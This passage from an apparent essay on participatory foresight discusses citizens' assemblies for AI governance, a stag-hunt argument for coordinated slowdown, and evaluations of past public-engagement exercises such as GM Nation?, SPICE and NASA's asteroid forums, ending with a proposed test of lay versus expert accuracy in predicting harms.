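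DemocracyNext's *AI governance* answers the objection about delay differently, suggesting that deliberation may be a way to intentionally slow decisions just enough to make them legitimate and safe. This is a good argument only if a company must wait for the panel's report before releasing a system, because otherwise deliberation doesn't delay the release.

### People affected everywhere

A national panel cannot speak for everyone whom an AI catastrophe would affect. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, see a global assembly as a counterweight to governments that treat AI as a national contest. Connected by Data, a British organisation that campaigns for public participation in decisions about data and AI, published five designs for global deliberation in the same year:

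- citizens review the results of AI summits and international scientific reports
- an independent global assembly considers AI as a whole
- local groups around the world hold a series of linked discussions
- software collects and combines the views of a large number of people
- organisers add questions about AI to assemblies on other subjects

A review by citizens is probably the easiest design to connect to a decision, because it follows an existing timetable and gives participants a text to respond to. But it limits them to what the summit or the scientists thought important. An independent assembly can choose its own agenda but has to find someone willing to receive its results.

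Organisers have already held a global assembly on a subject other than AI. Community Organisers' *Global Citizen's Assembly* (2026) reports that 105 people from more than 60 countries and territories discussed food and climate, with local organisations recruiting and supporting them. They met online for 14 three-hour sessions, 42 hours in total, between 17 January and 14 March 2026, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Climate and food from a global perspective*. A global assembly can therefore deliberate in about two months after recruiting its members.

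The assembly's small size matters more than the timetable. If an assembly of 105 people allocated seats by population, a country of ten million could expect about an eighth of a seat. Most countries would have no member, and an Indigenous people such as the Sámi would almost certainly have none. The linked local discussions in Connected by Data's third design would include far more people, but somebody would have to combine their conclusions without losing the disagreements.

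In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026), Landemore proposes a three-stage process that combines speed with broad participation. First, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do and should never do. A draft could be ready within months. People would then discuss the draft with one another online. Finally, local and national assemblies would meet, followed by a global assembly that could amend or replace the draft.

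Anthropic has shown that the first stage is technically feasible. Landemore reports that an AI interviewer questioned nearly 81,000 users of the company's chatbot, Claude, in 159 countries within a week. But chatbot users are an unrepresentative group that excludes people who refuse to use AI. Landemore also cites an investigation by The Economist, which found that 25 leading AI models often expressed more extreme values than the average person in any of 88 countries. She suggests having several models check one another, which would reveal some of the differences between them but not a bias they all share. She also proposes reporting the results by region, which would at least prevent a global average from hiding disagreements, such as whether to put privacy or development first.

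### The Citizens' Track and the United Nations

The Citizens' Track is a campaign to connect local and global deliberation to international decisions about AI. *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, by Tim Davies, summarises the campaign's 2026 white paper, which he wrote with three colleagues. They want organisers of AI summits and UN meetings to create "docking points", where officials would hear the conclusions of citizens' deliberations and respond to them. They also ask funders to pay for local assemblies and their links to global institutions, and practitioners to share reliable evidence and materials.

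The campaign launched the white paper in July 2026 at an official side event of the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN this week* describes the launch as a breakfast roundtable that also introduced a book of case studies. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* counts more than 3,000 participants at the Dialogue itself, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers.

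The Dialogue's co-chairs produced a summary. CADE's list of recurring themes includes "multistakeholder engagement", a term that usually refers to companies, researchers and campaign groups rather than citizens chosen by lot. According to the white paper's summary, participation can break deadlocks between governments and companies, but access to a side event falls far short of that. A simple way to measure progress at the next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, is to check whether an assembly's conclusions are on the main agenda and whether any government replies to them.

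Meanwhile the campaign is working on local deliberation. The website of the Citizens' Track on AI lists workshops in September 2026, online and in American cities, to design a toolkit for community assemblies. Connected by Data runs the campaign's secretariat for the time being. If local groups use the same core questions, their answers will be comparable across countries, but each group also needs room for its own questions.

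### An assembly to help set the pace

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing the automation of AI research, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

Landemore and Tang argue that companies and governments face what game theorists call a stag hunt. Several hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts. Each could catch a hare alone, a smaller but certain meal, so a hunter who doubts the others will go after a hare. For AI, the stag is a pace slow enough to make the technology safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

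A small gain in trust can change whether a company slows down. Suppose a company values the shared slowdown at 4, racing at 3 whatever the others do, and slowing down while a rival races at 0. If it thinks there is a probability p that all its rivals will slow down, slowing down is worth 4p on average, which is more than 3 only if p is above 75 per cent. If it has five rivals and thinks each is 90 per cent likely to keep its word, independently of the others, p is 0.9^5, or 59 per cent, and the company will race. If it thinks each is 95 per cent likely to do so, p is 77 per cent and the company will slow down.

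Landemore and Tang want two sources of trust. Evaluators inside the companies would check whether each company was keeping to the agreed pace. A citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and national governments would act as a witness all sides could believe. The assembly could recommend the thresholds that the evaluators apply, so that no company or government would judge its rivals by its own standard.

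This is the most interesting reply to the objection that an assembly has no authority over states, because players in a stag hunt need reassurance instead of orders. The reply depends on whether the AI race is a stag hunt. If a company values a lead over slower rivals at 5, more than the shared slowdown, it would race even if it trusted them completely. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance alone would not help. Landemore and Tang reply that a lead may ruin everyone, including the leader. A government that accepts the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk may find this less persuasive than one that accepts the AI experts' estimate.

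The Chinese and American governments would also have to believe what the assembly reported. Each might suspect the other of pressuring its own residents in the assembly, and neither would be likely to open a secret military project to evaluators. An assembly would be more useful for an agreement about commercial systems, which outsiders can already inspect to some extent, than for one about secret programmes.

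### When nobody has to act on the result

AI companies have consulted the public several times. In 2023 Anthropic trained a version of its model on principles from about 1,000 Americans, and according to Landemore this version gave less biased answers in some areas than the standard one. OpenAI funded ten teams to develop ways of collecting public views, and Meta held large online deliberations. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) treats Anthropic's and Meta's exercises as promising first steps towards democratic control. But the companies kept the power to decide. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which Landemore says a small internal team wrote with help from the model and a few outside experts.

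In the wider industry, consultation is mostly about customers. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compared 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations with what companies do. In the guidance, the most common reasons for involving outsiders were sharing decision-making power and understanding the setting in which people will use a system (26 organisations each), followed by anticipating risks better (22).

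The researchers then surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them. Only 11 per cent of those surveyed said that they involved outsiders to give affected people a say, while 58 per cent did so to understand stakeholders' needs. The gap was also clear in whom they involved:

| Group | Workers who said their system affects this group | Workers who said they involved it |
|---|---|---|
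| General public | 28% | 4% |
| Affected people who do not use the system | 32% | 11% |

Workers were no more likely to involve a group when they expected their system to affect it. The most common methods were prototype and usability tests, which usually come after managers have decided what the system is for. None of the ten interviewees had seen users or other affected people help choose a system's purpose. One had reported serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that the managers cared only about bad publicity.

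Most of the survey participants came from an online recruitment service, and the sample was mainly male and British, so the percentages may not apply to the companies that build the most advanced systems. Kallina and colleagues expect that people who answer a survey about involving stakeholders are more interested in the subject than their coworkers are. If so, ordinary practice may be worse than the results suggest. They want the law to require companies to explain, in an assessment at the very start of a project, how they agreed the system's purpose with the communities it will affect.

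Public bodies can act more easily on a panel's advice when they asked for it and it concerns their own work. The government of Snohomish County, Washington, wanted to know how it should use AI in its own work. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that 40 randomly selected residents met over three weekends and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. The county can carry out many of these without anyone else's permission, but it does not control when a company releases a new model.

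A government could require companies to answer each of a panel's recommendations in writing before releasing an advanced AI system, and could make the most important thresholds conditions of a licence. Landemore expects less from a global AI constitution. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners cite when somebody violates it. She accepts that many signatories violate the declaration daily. A similar document on AI might slowly change what companies consider acceptable, but it would be a weak safeguard against a system they plan to release next month.

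Somebody also has to keep pressing for action after a panel ends. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and democratic publics* criticises research on AI and democracy for concentrating on random selection and deliberation and neglecting the lasting publics that shape collective behaviour. Trade unions, political parties and campaign groups can ask a company every month what it has done about a recommendation, or make a minister's failure to reply an election issue. An organiser should therefore brief these groups while the panel is still meeting, without letting them choose its members or write its conclusions.

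## Judging whether participatory foresight has worked

Once the panel on the oilseed rape has reported and the minister has answered every recommendation, somebody has to judge whether the exercise was worth the money. They can apply three separate tests. Accuracy is whether the harms that participants identified later occurred, influence is whether the exercise changed a decision, and process is whether the organisers ran it fairly and competently.

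An exercise can succeed on process, influence or accuracy and fail on the other two. A fair and careful panel might warn of resistant weeds that never appear, while a chaotic public meeting might produce a complaint about leaking sprayers that persuades the minister to tighten the licence. Evaluators mostly look at process because they can hand out a questionnaire as people leave, whereas influence may take months to show and accuracy may take years.

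### Nine criteria for a sound exercise

The standard list of criteria comes from a literature review that Gene Rowe and Lynn Frewer published in 2000. Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2008) explain in *Analysis of a normative framework for evaluating public engagement exercises* that the list has two parts. Acceptance criteria concern whether people are likely to see the exercise as fair, and process criteria concern how well the organisers designed and ran it.

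| Criterion | Type | What an evaluator checks |
|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | Acceptance | Participants are a broad sample of the affected public |
| Independence | Acceptance | The organisers are unbiased |
| Early involvement | Acceptance | People join as soon as value judgements matter |
| Influence | Acceptance | The results have a real effect on policy |
| Transparency | Acceptance | The public can see what is happening and how officials decide |
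| Resource accessibility | Process | Participants have what they need to do the task |
| Task definition | Process | Participants know what the task is |
| Structured decision making | Process | The exercise has a clear way to reach and display its conclusions |
| Cost effectiveness | Process | The results justify the expense |

None of the nine criteria concerns accuracy, so a panel could meet them all and still be wrong about every harm it listed.

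Rowe and Frewer did not expect every criterion to suit every exercise. If an organiser deliberately gives spray workers six of 40 seats, the panel will fail a strict test of representativeness. An evaluator should therefore judge the panel against the organiser's stated reason for choosing it.

Good evaluations are rare. Rowe and colleagues found little evidence for the benefits that advocates claim, such as better decisions and more trust. One reason is that many sponsors regard engaging the public as a success in itself. Another is that organisers often evaluate their own exercises and tend to comment on what went well.

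### How participants judged GM Nation?

In 2003 the British government sponsored a national debate, GM Nation?, on whether to allow commercial GM crops. More than 30,000 people took part in over 600 meetings and other events. Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, the debate's officially accredited but independent evaluators, report that the government had promised to consider lay views as well as expert advice. They concluded that the debate was innovative but had important flaws.

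Rowe and colleagues, from the same team, studied the six main meetings, which about 1,000 people attended. Participants received booklets with arguments for and against GM crops but had no time to read them. They split into small groups, and each group elected a moderator from among its members. Each group steered its own discussion, and the moderators summarised the discussions for everyone at the end.

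On the day, 620 people completed a short questionnaire. It covered every criterion except cost effectiveness, which the evaluators thought participants could not sensibly judge.

| Criterion | Statement, in brief | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | Participants were a fair cross-section of the public | 34% | 57% |
| Independence | The organisers were not promoting a particular view | 61% | 18% |
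| Early involvement | The event came too late to influence policy | 80% | 11% |
| Influence | The government will take the feedback seriously | 16% | 72% |
| Transparency | There was no hidden agenda | 23% | 56% |
| Resources | I had all the information I wanted | 34% | 51% |
| Resources | There was enough time for everyone to speak | 49% | 45% |
| Task definition | I knew what I was supposed to do | 71% | 20% |
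| Structured dialogue | I was able to have my say | 78% | 15% |

Most participants thought they had been able to speak but expected the government to ignore them. A statistical analysis of the answers found that people who doubted the debate's influence also tended to suspect a hidden agenda, but these doubts had little connection with whether they had understood the task or been able to speak. A single question about overall satisfaction would have mixed judgements about taking part with judgements about the debate's influence and motives.

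The wording of the question also affected the results. In a second, longer questionnaire, which 420 people filled in at home, 49 per cent agreed that participants were fairly typical of those whom GM issues would affect, compared with the 34 per cent who had earlier called them a fair cross-section of the public. Some of the gap may come from differences in who returned the second questionnaire, but the two statements also describe different populations, so an evaluator has to decide which population matters before writing the question.

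By either standard, the people who attended the meetings were unusual. About two thirds of respondents had a degree, compared with a fifth of British adults. The organisers had also convened closed groups, whose members they chose. They presented these groups as a control and used them to argue that the general public's values were not completely different from those of an activist minority. According to the Open University, two critics, Campbell and Townsend, disputed this. The organisers then played the claim down and said the groups were mainly useful for showing how views developed.

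Participants can report reliably on whether they had a chance to speak. But when 72 per cent say the government won't take them seriously, they are making a forecast, which an evaluator has to check against what the government did.

### What the government decided about GM crops

In March 2004 the government refused to allow commercial growing of GM beet and GM oilseed rape, and approved one GM maize with conditions. Bayer, the maize's developer, withdrew it within weeks. Most participants in GM Nation? had been hostile to GM crops, so they might appear to have largely got what they wanted.

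But the government also had a reason from large field trials, which had found that weedkiller-tolerant GM beet and oilseed rape left less food for wildlife than conventional varieties did, while the GM maize left more. Unlike public hostility, these results explain the approval as well as the refusals. The debate may have made it easier to refuse the crops, or led to stricter conditions on the maize, but a decision that matches what participants wanted is weak evidence that they influenced it.

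### Two forums without a promised reply

The US National Citizens' Technology Forum had less chance of influencing anyone. In March 2008, researchers brought together 74 people at six sites across the country to discuss technologies that might enhance human abilities, such as brain implants. Participants read a 61-page briefing, met in person for two weekends, and joined people from the other sites for nine two-hour online sessions in between. Each participant received $500, and each site wrote its own consensus report (Hamlett, Cobb and Guston, *National Citizens' Technology Forum*, 2008).

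All six groups worried about whether regulation would be effective and wanted the public to have more information. Five wanted research to prioritize treating disease over enhancing healthy people. Only three raised the danger of terrorists or unexpected military uses.

Participants learned something, since their average score on six factual questions rose from 4 to 5.3. The share with no opinion on whether the risks outweighed the benefits fell from 55 to 3 per cent. The share who thought the risks were greater rose from 6 to 28 per cent, and the share who thought the benefits were greater rose from 23 to 46 per cent. Although participants disagreed on this main question, 81 per cent of them endorsed almost every major point in their group's consensus report.

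Hamlett and colleagues organised the forum and were enthusiastic about it. They did not give the questionnaires to a similar group that did not take part, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from deliberation and how much from thinking about the subject for a month.

Recruiters told people that the forum would produce recommendations for policymakers, but *The U.S. National Citizens' Technology Forum on Human Enhancement* states that it had no formal or direct link to policymakers' decisions. Powell, Delborne and Colin (2011), in *Beyond Engagement Exercises*, report that most participants saw the forum as a research project and did not expect it to have much political effect. Over the month, participants became more confident that they could discuss such technologies but less confident that their opinions could affect political outcomes.

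In World Wide Views on Global Warming, a far larger exercise, about 4,000 people in 38 countries spent 26 September 2009 discussing climate policy, ten weeks before the UN summit in Copenhagen. The Danish Board of Technology coordinated the meetings. All participants received the same information and voted on the same questions, so the organisers could compare results across countries. About nine in ten considered it urgent to reach an agreement at the summit.

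The summit ended without a binding agreement. The organisers showed that they could run the same deliberation on several continents at once, but the negotiators had not promised to respond to the results, and there is no sign that the votes changed their positions. Running a forum alongside international negotiations is difficult even when officials are friendly. American researchers who helped organise a later exercise on biodiversity found that decision-makers welcomed the idea but had no place for the results in their procedures.

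### The SPICE balloon and the power to withhold approval

Britain's SPICE project (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) had a stronger link between advice and action. Its researchers wanted to pump water through a hose to a balloon one kilometre above an airfield in Norfolk. The water was harmless, but the equipment might one day have carried particles to cool the planet.

The research councils that funded the project put it through a staged review. An independent panel had to be satisfied on five points before the test could go ahead:

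- the test was safe
- it complied with the relevant rules
- the researchers had explained its purpose clearly
- they had considered how others might use the technology later
- they had found out what the public and interested groups thought

Researchers at Cardiff University held workshops with about 30 members of the public, and the panel considered the results. Nearly all the participants were willing to let the test go ahead, although few were comfortable with the idea of putting particles into the stratosphere. In June 2011 the panel decided that the project had met the first two conditions but needed to do more on the other three.

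The funders postponed the test that September, while campaign groups were calling for them to cancel it. In May 2012 the project's leader, Matthew Watson, abandoned the test. He cited the lack of rules for geoengineering experiments and concern about a patent application that people connected with the project had filed for similar technology.

The review affected the project because the panel could withhold approval. It delayed the test before launch, over questions that a safety assessment would have left out. Harvard's SCoPEx team, by contrast, had already booked its flight when the Saami Council objected. The influence of the public workshops is less obvious, since their participants were willing to see the test happen and it never did. Crediting "public engagement" with stopping SPICE would combine the workshops, the panel, the campaigners and the patent dispute, not all of which worked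 against the test.

### NASA's choice of asteroid mission

In 2014 NASA was choosing between two ways to bring asteroid material into orbit around the Moon, where astronauts could visit it. Option A was to capture a whole asteroid about ten metres across. Option B was to pick up a boulder from a much larger asteroid.

The American network ECAST held a day-long forum in Phoenix and another in Boston that November. In *How Would You Defend the Planet From Asteroids?*, Farooque and Kessler (2023) recall that the organisers planned for at most 80 people in each city. The organisers had confirmed 113 people for Phoenix, expecting at least a fifth to stay away, but 98 came. Participants received $100 each.

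Participants preferred Option B by three to one, mainly because it could help develop ways to protect the Earth from asteroids. NASA's specialists found the vote more useful after ECAST went back to the notes from each table to work out people's reasons.

ECAST gave NASA's managers early results before they decided. *ASU-led partnership engages citizens in NASA's Asteroid Initiative* (ASU News, 2015) reports that NASA chose Option B in early 2015. Tomblin, Worthington and colleagues published the final results in *Informing NASA's Asteroid Initiative* (2015) on 30 August, months later, so ECAST would have missed the decision if it had waited for the complete analysis.

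This is the best evidence of influence from any of these exercises, but the effect was probably small. Farooque coordinated ECAST and Kessler ran NASA's side of the project, so both have an interest in its success. Even so, they write that the results were not among NASA's formal criteria, although its leaders asked for a summary. Lindley Johnson, NASA's planetary defence officer, says that public support was not the deciding factor but may have pushed Option B "over the threshold". He had expected the public to choose Option B because he thought it was the logical option. If NASA's leaders were leaning the same way, the forums mostly reassured them. A three-to-one vote for Option A would have been a better test of NASA's willingness to listen.

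The forums also had to work with a narrow question. The asteroid mission was controversial among scientists, and some NASA managers found ECAST's early, broad questions about it provocative. NASA's team decided to focus on how to capture an asteroid and leave aside whether to do it. That probably helped the forums influence the choice, since NASA could accept either answer, but it also meant that participants could not advise against the mission as a whole.

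Participants added to the discussion of who should defend the planet, and named twice as many plausible difficulties as the briefing had listed. They overwhelmingly wanted NASA to lead this work with other countries, while many people inside NASA thought the agency should only help astronomers watch for threats.

The Asteroid Initiative ended in 2017, and NASA never held another such forum. Kessler thinks the first ones were possible because his team had its own budget, support from senior managers and a mandate to work with outsiders. According to Farooque, other federal agencies have since paid for much larger forums but have not used them to make decisions about their programmes.

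An organiser can measure influence better than any of these exercises did, using a method that would have taken NASA's leaders only an afternoon. Before the panel meets, the officials responsible would write down what they expect to decide, how sure they are, and what might change their minds. An outsider would keep the document. After the panel has reported, the officials would write down their decision and the reason for each change. The evaluator would then compare these reasons with the minutes of the officials' meetings.

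### Early warnings and false alarms

The largest collection of evidence on accuracy is about early warnings in general. It comes from two European Environment Agency reports called *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001 and 2013). In most of the first report's 14 case studies, which include asbestos and the collapse of fisheries, the authorities did nothing for years after an early warning. For example, a British factory inspector described the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. One of the Agency's 12 lessons is to use lay and local knowledge alongside specialist expertise.

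Critics can object that the Agency chose its cases with hindsight. It started from disasters and looked back for warnings, and so many people issue warnings that such a search will nearly always find one. Suppose a correct warning preceded each of 14 disasters. If people had given 50 warnings in all, 28 per cent were right. If they had given 5,000, only 0.28 per cent were. The case studies don't show which figure is closer to the truth, because they leave out the warnings that came to nothing.

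The Agency did try to be fair. It asked its authors to judge officials by the "spirit of the times" rather than by what became known later, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. This protects officials from unfair blame, but it doesn't recover the missing warnings. The Agency also looked for cases in which precautions had proved unnecessary and invited industry to suggest some. It found none strong enough for the first report.

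For the second report, Hansen and Tickner made a more thorough search in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. From the literature and interviews with experts, they collected 88 cases that somebody had described as regulation against a harmless or exaggerated risk. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the risk was not real. Four cases met this definition.

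| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| The jury is still out | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No regulator acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three genuine false alarms were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, limits on irradiated food, and extra maize planting in the United States for fear of a crop disease.

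Most of the 88 cases came from writers who thought governments regulate too much, so they presumably included those writers' best examples. Only four held up as false warnings, which counts against these critics. But four in 88 is a poor guide to how often warnings are wrong. The false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism led many British parents to refuse the vaccine, yet Hansen and Tickner leave it out of the four because no regulator restricted the vaccine. That makes sense in a study of regulation, but anyone scoring a foresight panel would have to count such a warning as a mistake.

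The number of false alarms also depends heavily on the 32 undecided cases, which include GM organisms. If all of them turned out to be harmless, it could rise from four to 36. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomes the attempt to count false alarms but argues that the researchers used questionable criteria and labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently.

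The swine flu case shows why a warning can be reasonable even if the harm never comes. In early 1976, a new flu virus infected soldiers at an American army base and killed one of them. It resembled the virus behind the 1918–19 pandemic, and the government set out to vaccinate the whole population. No epidemic followed. Officials stopped the programme after about 40 million people had been vaccinated, because some of them had developed a rare nerve disease. By mid-December, officials knew of 107 cases of the disease, including six deaths.

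Hansen and Tickner think the decision was defensible given what scientists knew, but they are more critical of how officials handled disagreement. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. The head of the disease control agency thought distribution would then take too long, and the advisory committee never properly discussed the idea. A plural report would have given President Ford both options, with the reasons for each.

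The Agency's reports do not show whether lay people give better warnings than experts. Scientists, doctors and inspectors gave many of the early warnings, and nobody compared their record with that of a panel of citizens.

### Why accuracy is seldom measured

One obstacle is that scenarios carry no probabilities. If a team writes three scenarios for the oilseed rape and events resemble one of them, the team may have been perceptive or may only have covered the obvious possibilities. Writing ten scenarios would make a resemblance more likely without improving the team's foresight. The recommendations of the American forum on human enhancement are equally hard to score, because no event could prove that "effective regulation" was a mistaken concern.

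Warnings can also prevent the harm they describe. Because Britain refused to license the GM oilseed rape in 2004, nobody could observe what large-scale growing would have done to its farmland birds. The Millennium Bug, which edie mentions as a possible false alarm for future study, is even harder to judge. Programmers spent years correcting dates in old software before 2000, so the lack of major failures could mean that they had exaggerated the danger or that they had fixed it. To find out, a researcher would need to look at similar organisations that had made few repairs.

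The third obstacle is the lack of a comparison group. If a citizens' panel lists 40 harms and 12 of them occur, it is hard to tell whether the panel did well, because a few engineers might quickly have listed the same 12. Forecasting tournaments deal with these problems better because everyone gives probabilities for the same dated questions. But the organisers supply those questions, and a foresight panel is useful largely for identifying dangers that the organisers did not think to ask about.

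### A test that would measure accuracy

A fair test would compare lay, expert and mixed groups that list harms in advance. It would suit a technology that is about to come into wide use, such as an AI system that advises patients before they see a doctor. The organisers could run it like this:

1. They form 60 groups of six people: 20 lay, 20 expert and 20 mixed. A lottery decides which lay participants and which experts join the mixed groups.
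2. Every group gets the same briefing, the same amount of time and a limit of 40 harms.
3. For each harm, the group writes down who would suffer it, how it would happen, the probability that it occurs within three years, and what evidence would settle the matter.
4. An outsider stores the lists. If a group finds a danger that somebody should act on immediately, the organisers publish it and score it separately.
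5. After three years, assessors who do not know which group wrote which item compare the lists with incident records that the organisers chose at the start.

Two measures then summarise each list. Precision is the share of listed harms that occurred, and recall is the share of recorded harms that the group had listed. If a lay group lists 40 harms, 12 of them occur, and the records contain 30 different harms in all, precision is 30% and recall is 40%.

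precision = 12 / 40 = 30 per cent

recall = 12 / 30 = 40 per cent

The group missed 18 recorded harms, and 28 of its warnings had not come true within three years. Recall and precision are both necessary because a group could raise its recall by listing everything it could think of, or raise its precision by listing only a few near-certainties. Comparing the group's probabilities with the outcomes also tests whether its confidence was justified. If the group had given each of its 40 harms a 30 per cent chance, it should have expected 12 to occur, which is the number that did. If it had called them all certain, it would have been badly overconfident.

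An organiser deciding whom to invite needs to know what each group adds to the others. Imagine that two expert groups also list 40 harms each:

| Group | Listed harms that occurred | Recall | Also on the first expert group's list | Recall combined with the first expert group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert group | 15 | 50% | – | – |
| Second expert group | 14 | 47% | 11 | 60% |
| Lay group | 12 | 40% | 6 | 70% |

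The lay group did worst on its own, but it contributed six harms that the first expert group had missed, while the second expert group contributed three. The second expert group was needed to show that the lay group was the better addition, because any added group is likely to contribute something.

The test needs many groups of each kind because one list would give only a rough estimate of precision. Even if the 40 harms were independent of one another, a precision of 30 per cent would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 16 to 44 per cent.

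The assessors would also have to decide what counts as a match. A prediction such as "people lose trust in doctors" could fit almost any bad news, whereas "the system tells patients with chest pain to wait" is easy to check. Two assessors should judge each item separately and publish how often they agreed. They should mark harms that were already in the records on the day of the exercise, since anyone could have looked those up. They should also report severe harms separately, because a count gives a missed appointment the same weight as a death.

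Incident records also have gaps, which could bias the test against the people organisers most want to hear from. Journalists and regulators may never learn that the system gives bad advice to patients who speak little English. A lay group that predicted this would then lose marks for a correct prediction. Nobody had measured caesium on the Cumbrian fells before Chernobyl, so no record could settle the farmers' question about earlier contamination. The organisers could reduce the problem by paying for a survey of affected patients after three years and publishing the scores with and without its results.

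The test would reveal much less about catastrophes. If a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening within the three years, it will probably not happen, and a group that warned of it will look no better than one that invented a danger. The assessors could look for near misses instead, such as a doctor catching dangerous advice just before a patient followed it, but the organisers would have to persuade the clinics to start recording them before the first patient uses the system.
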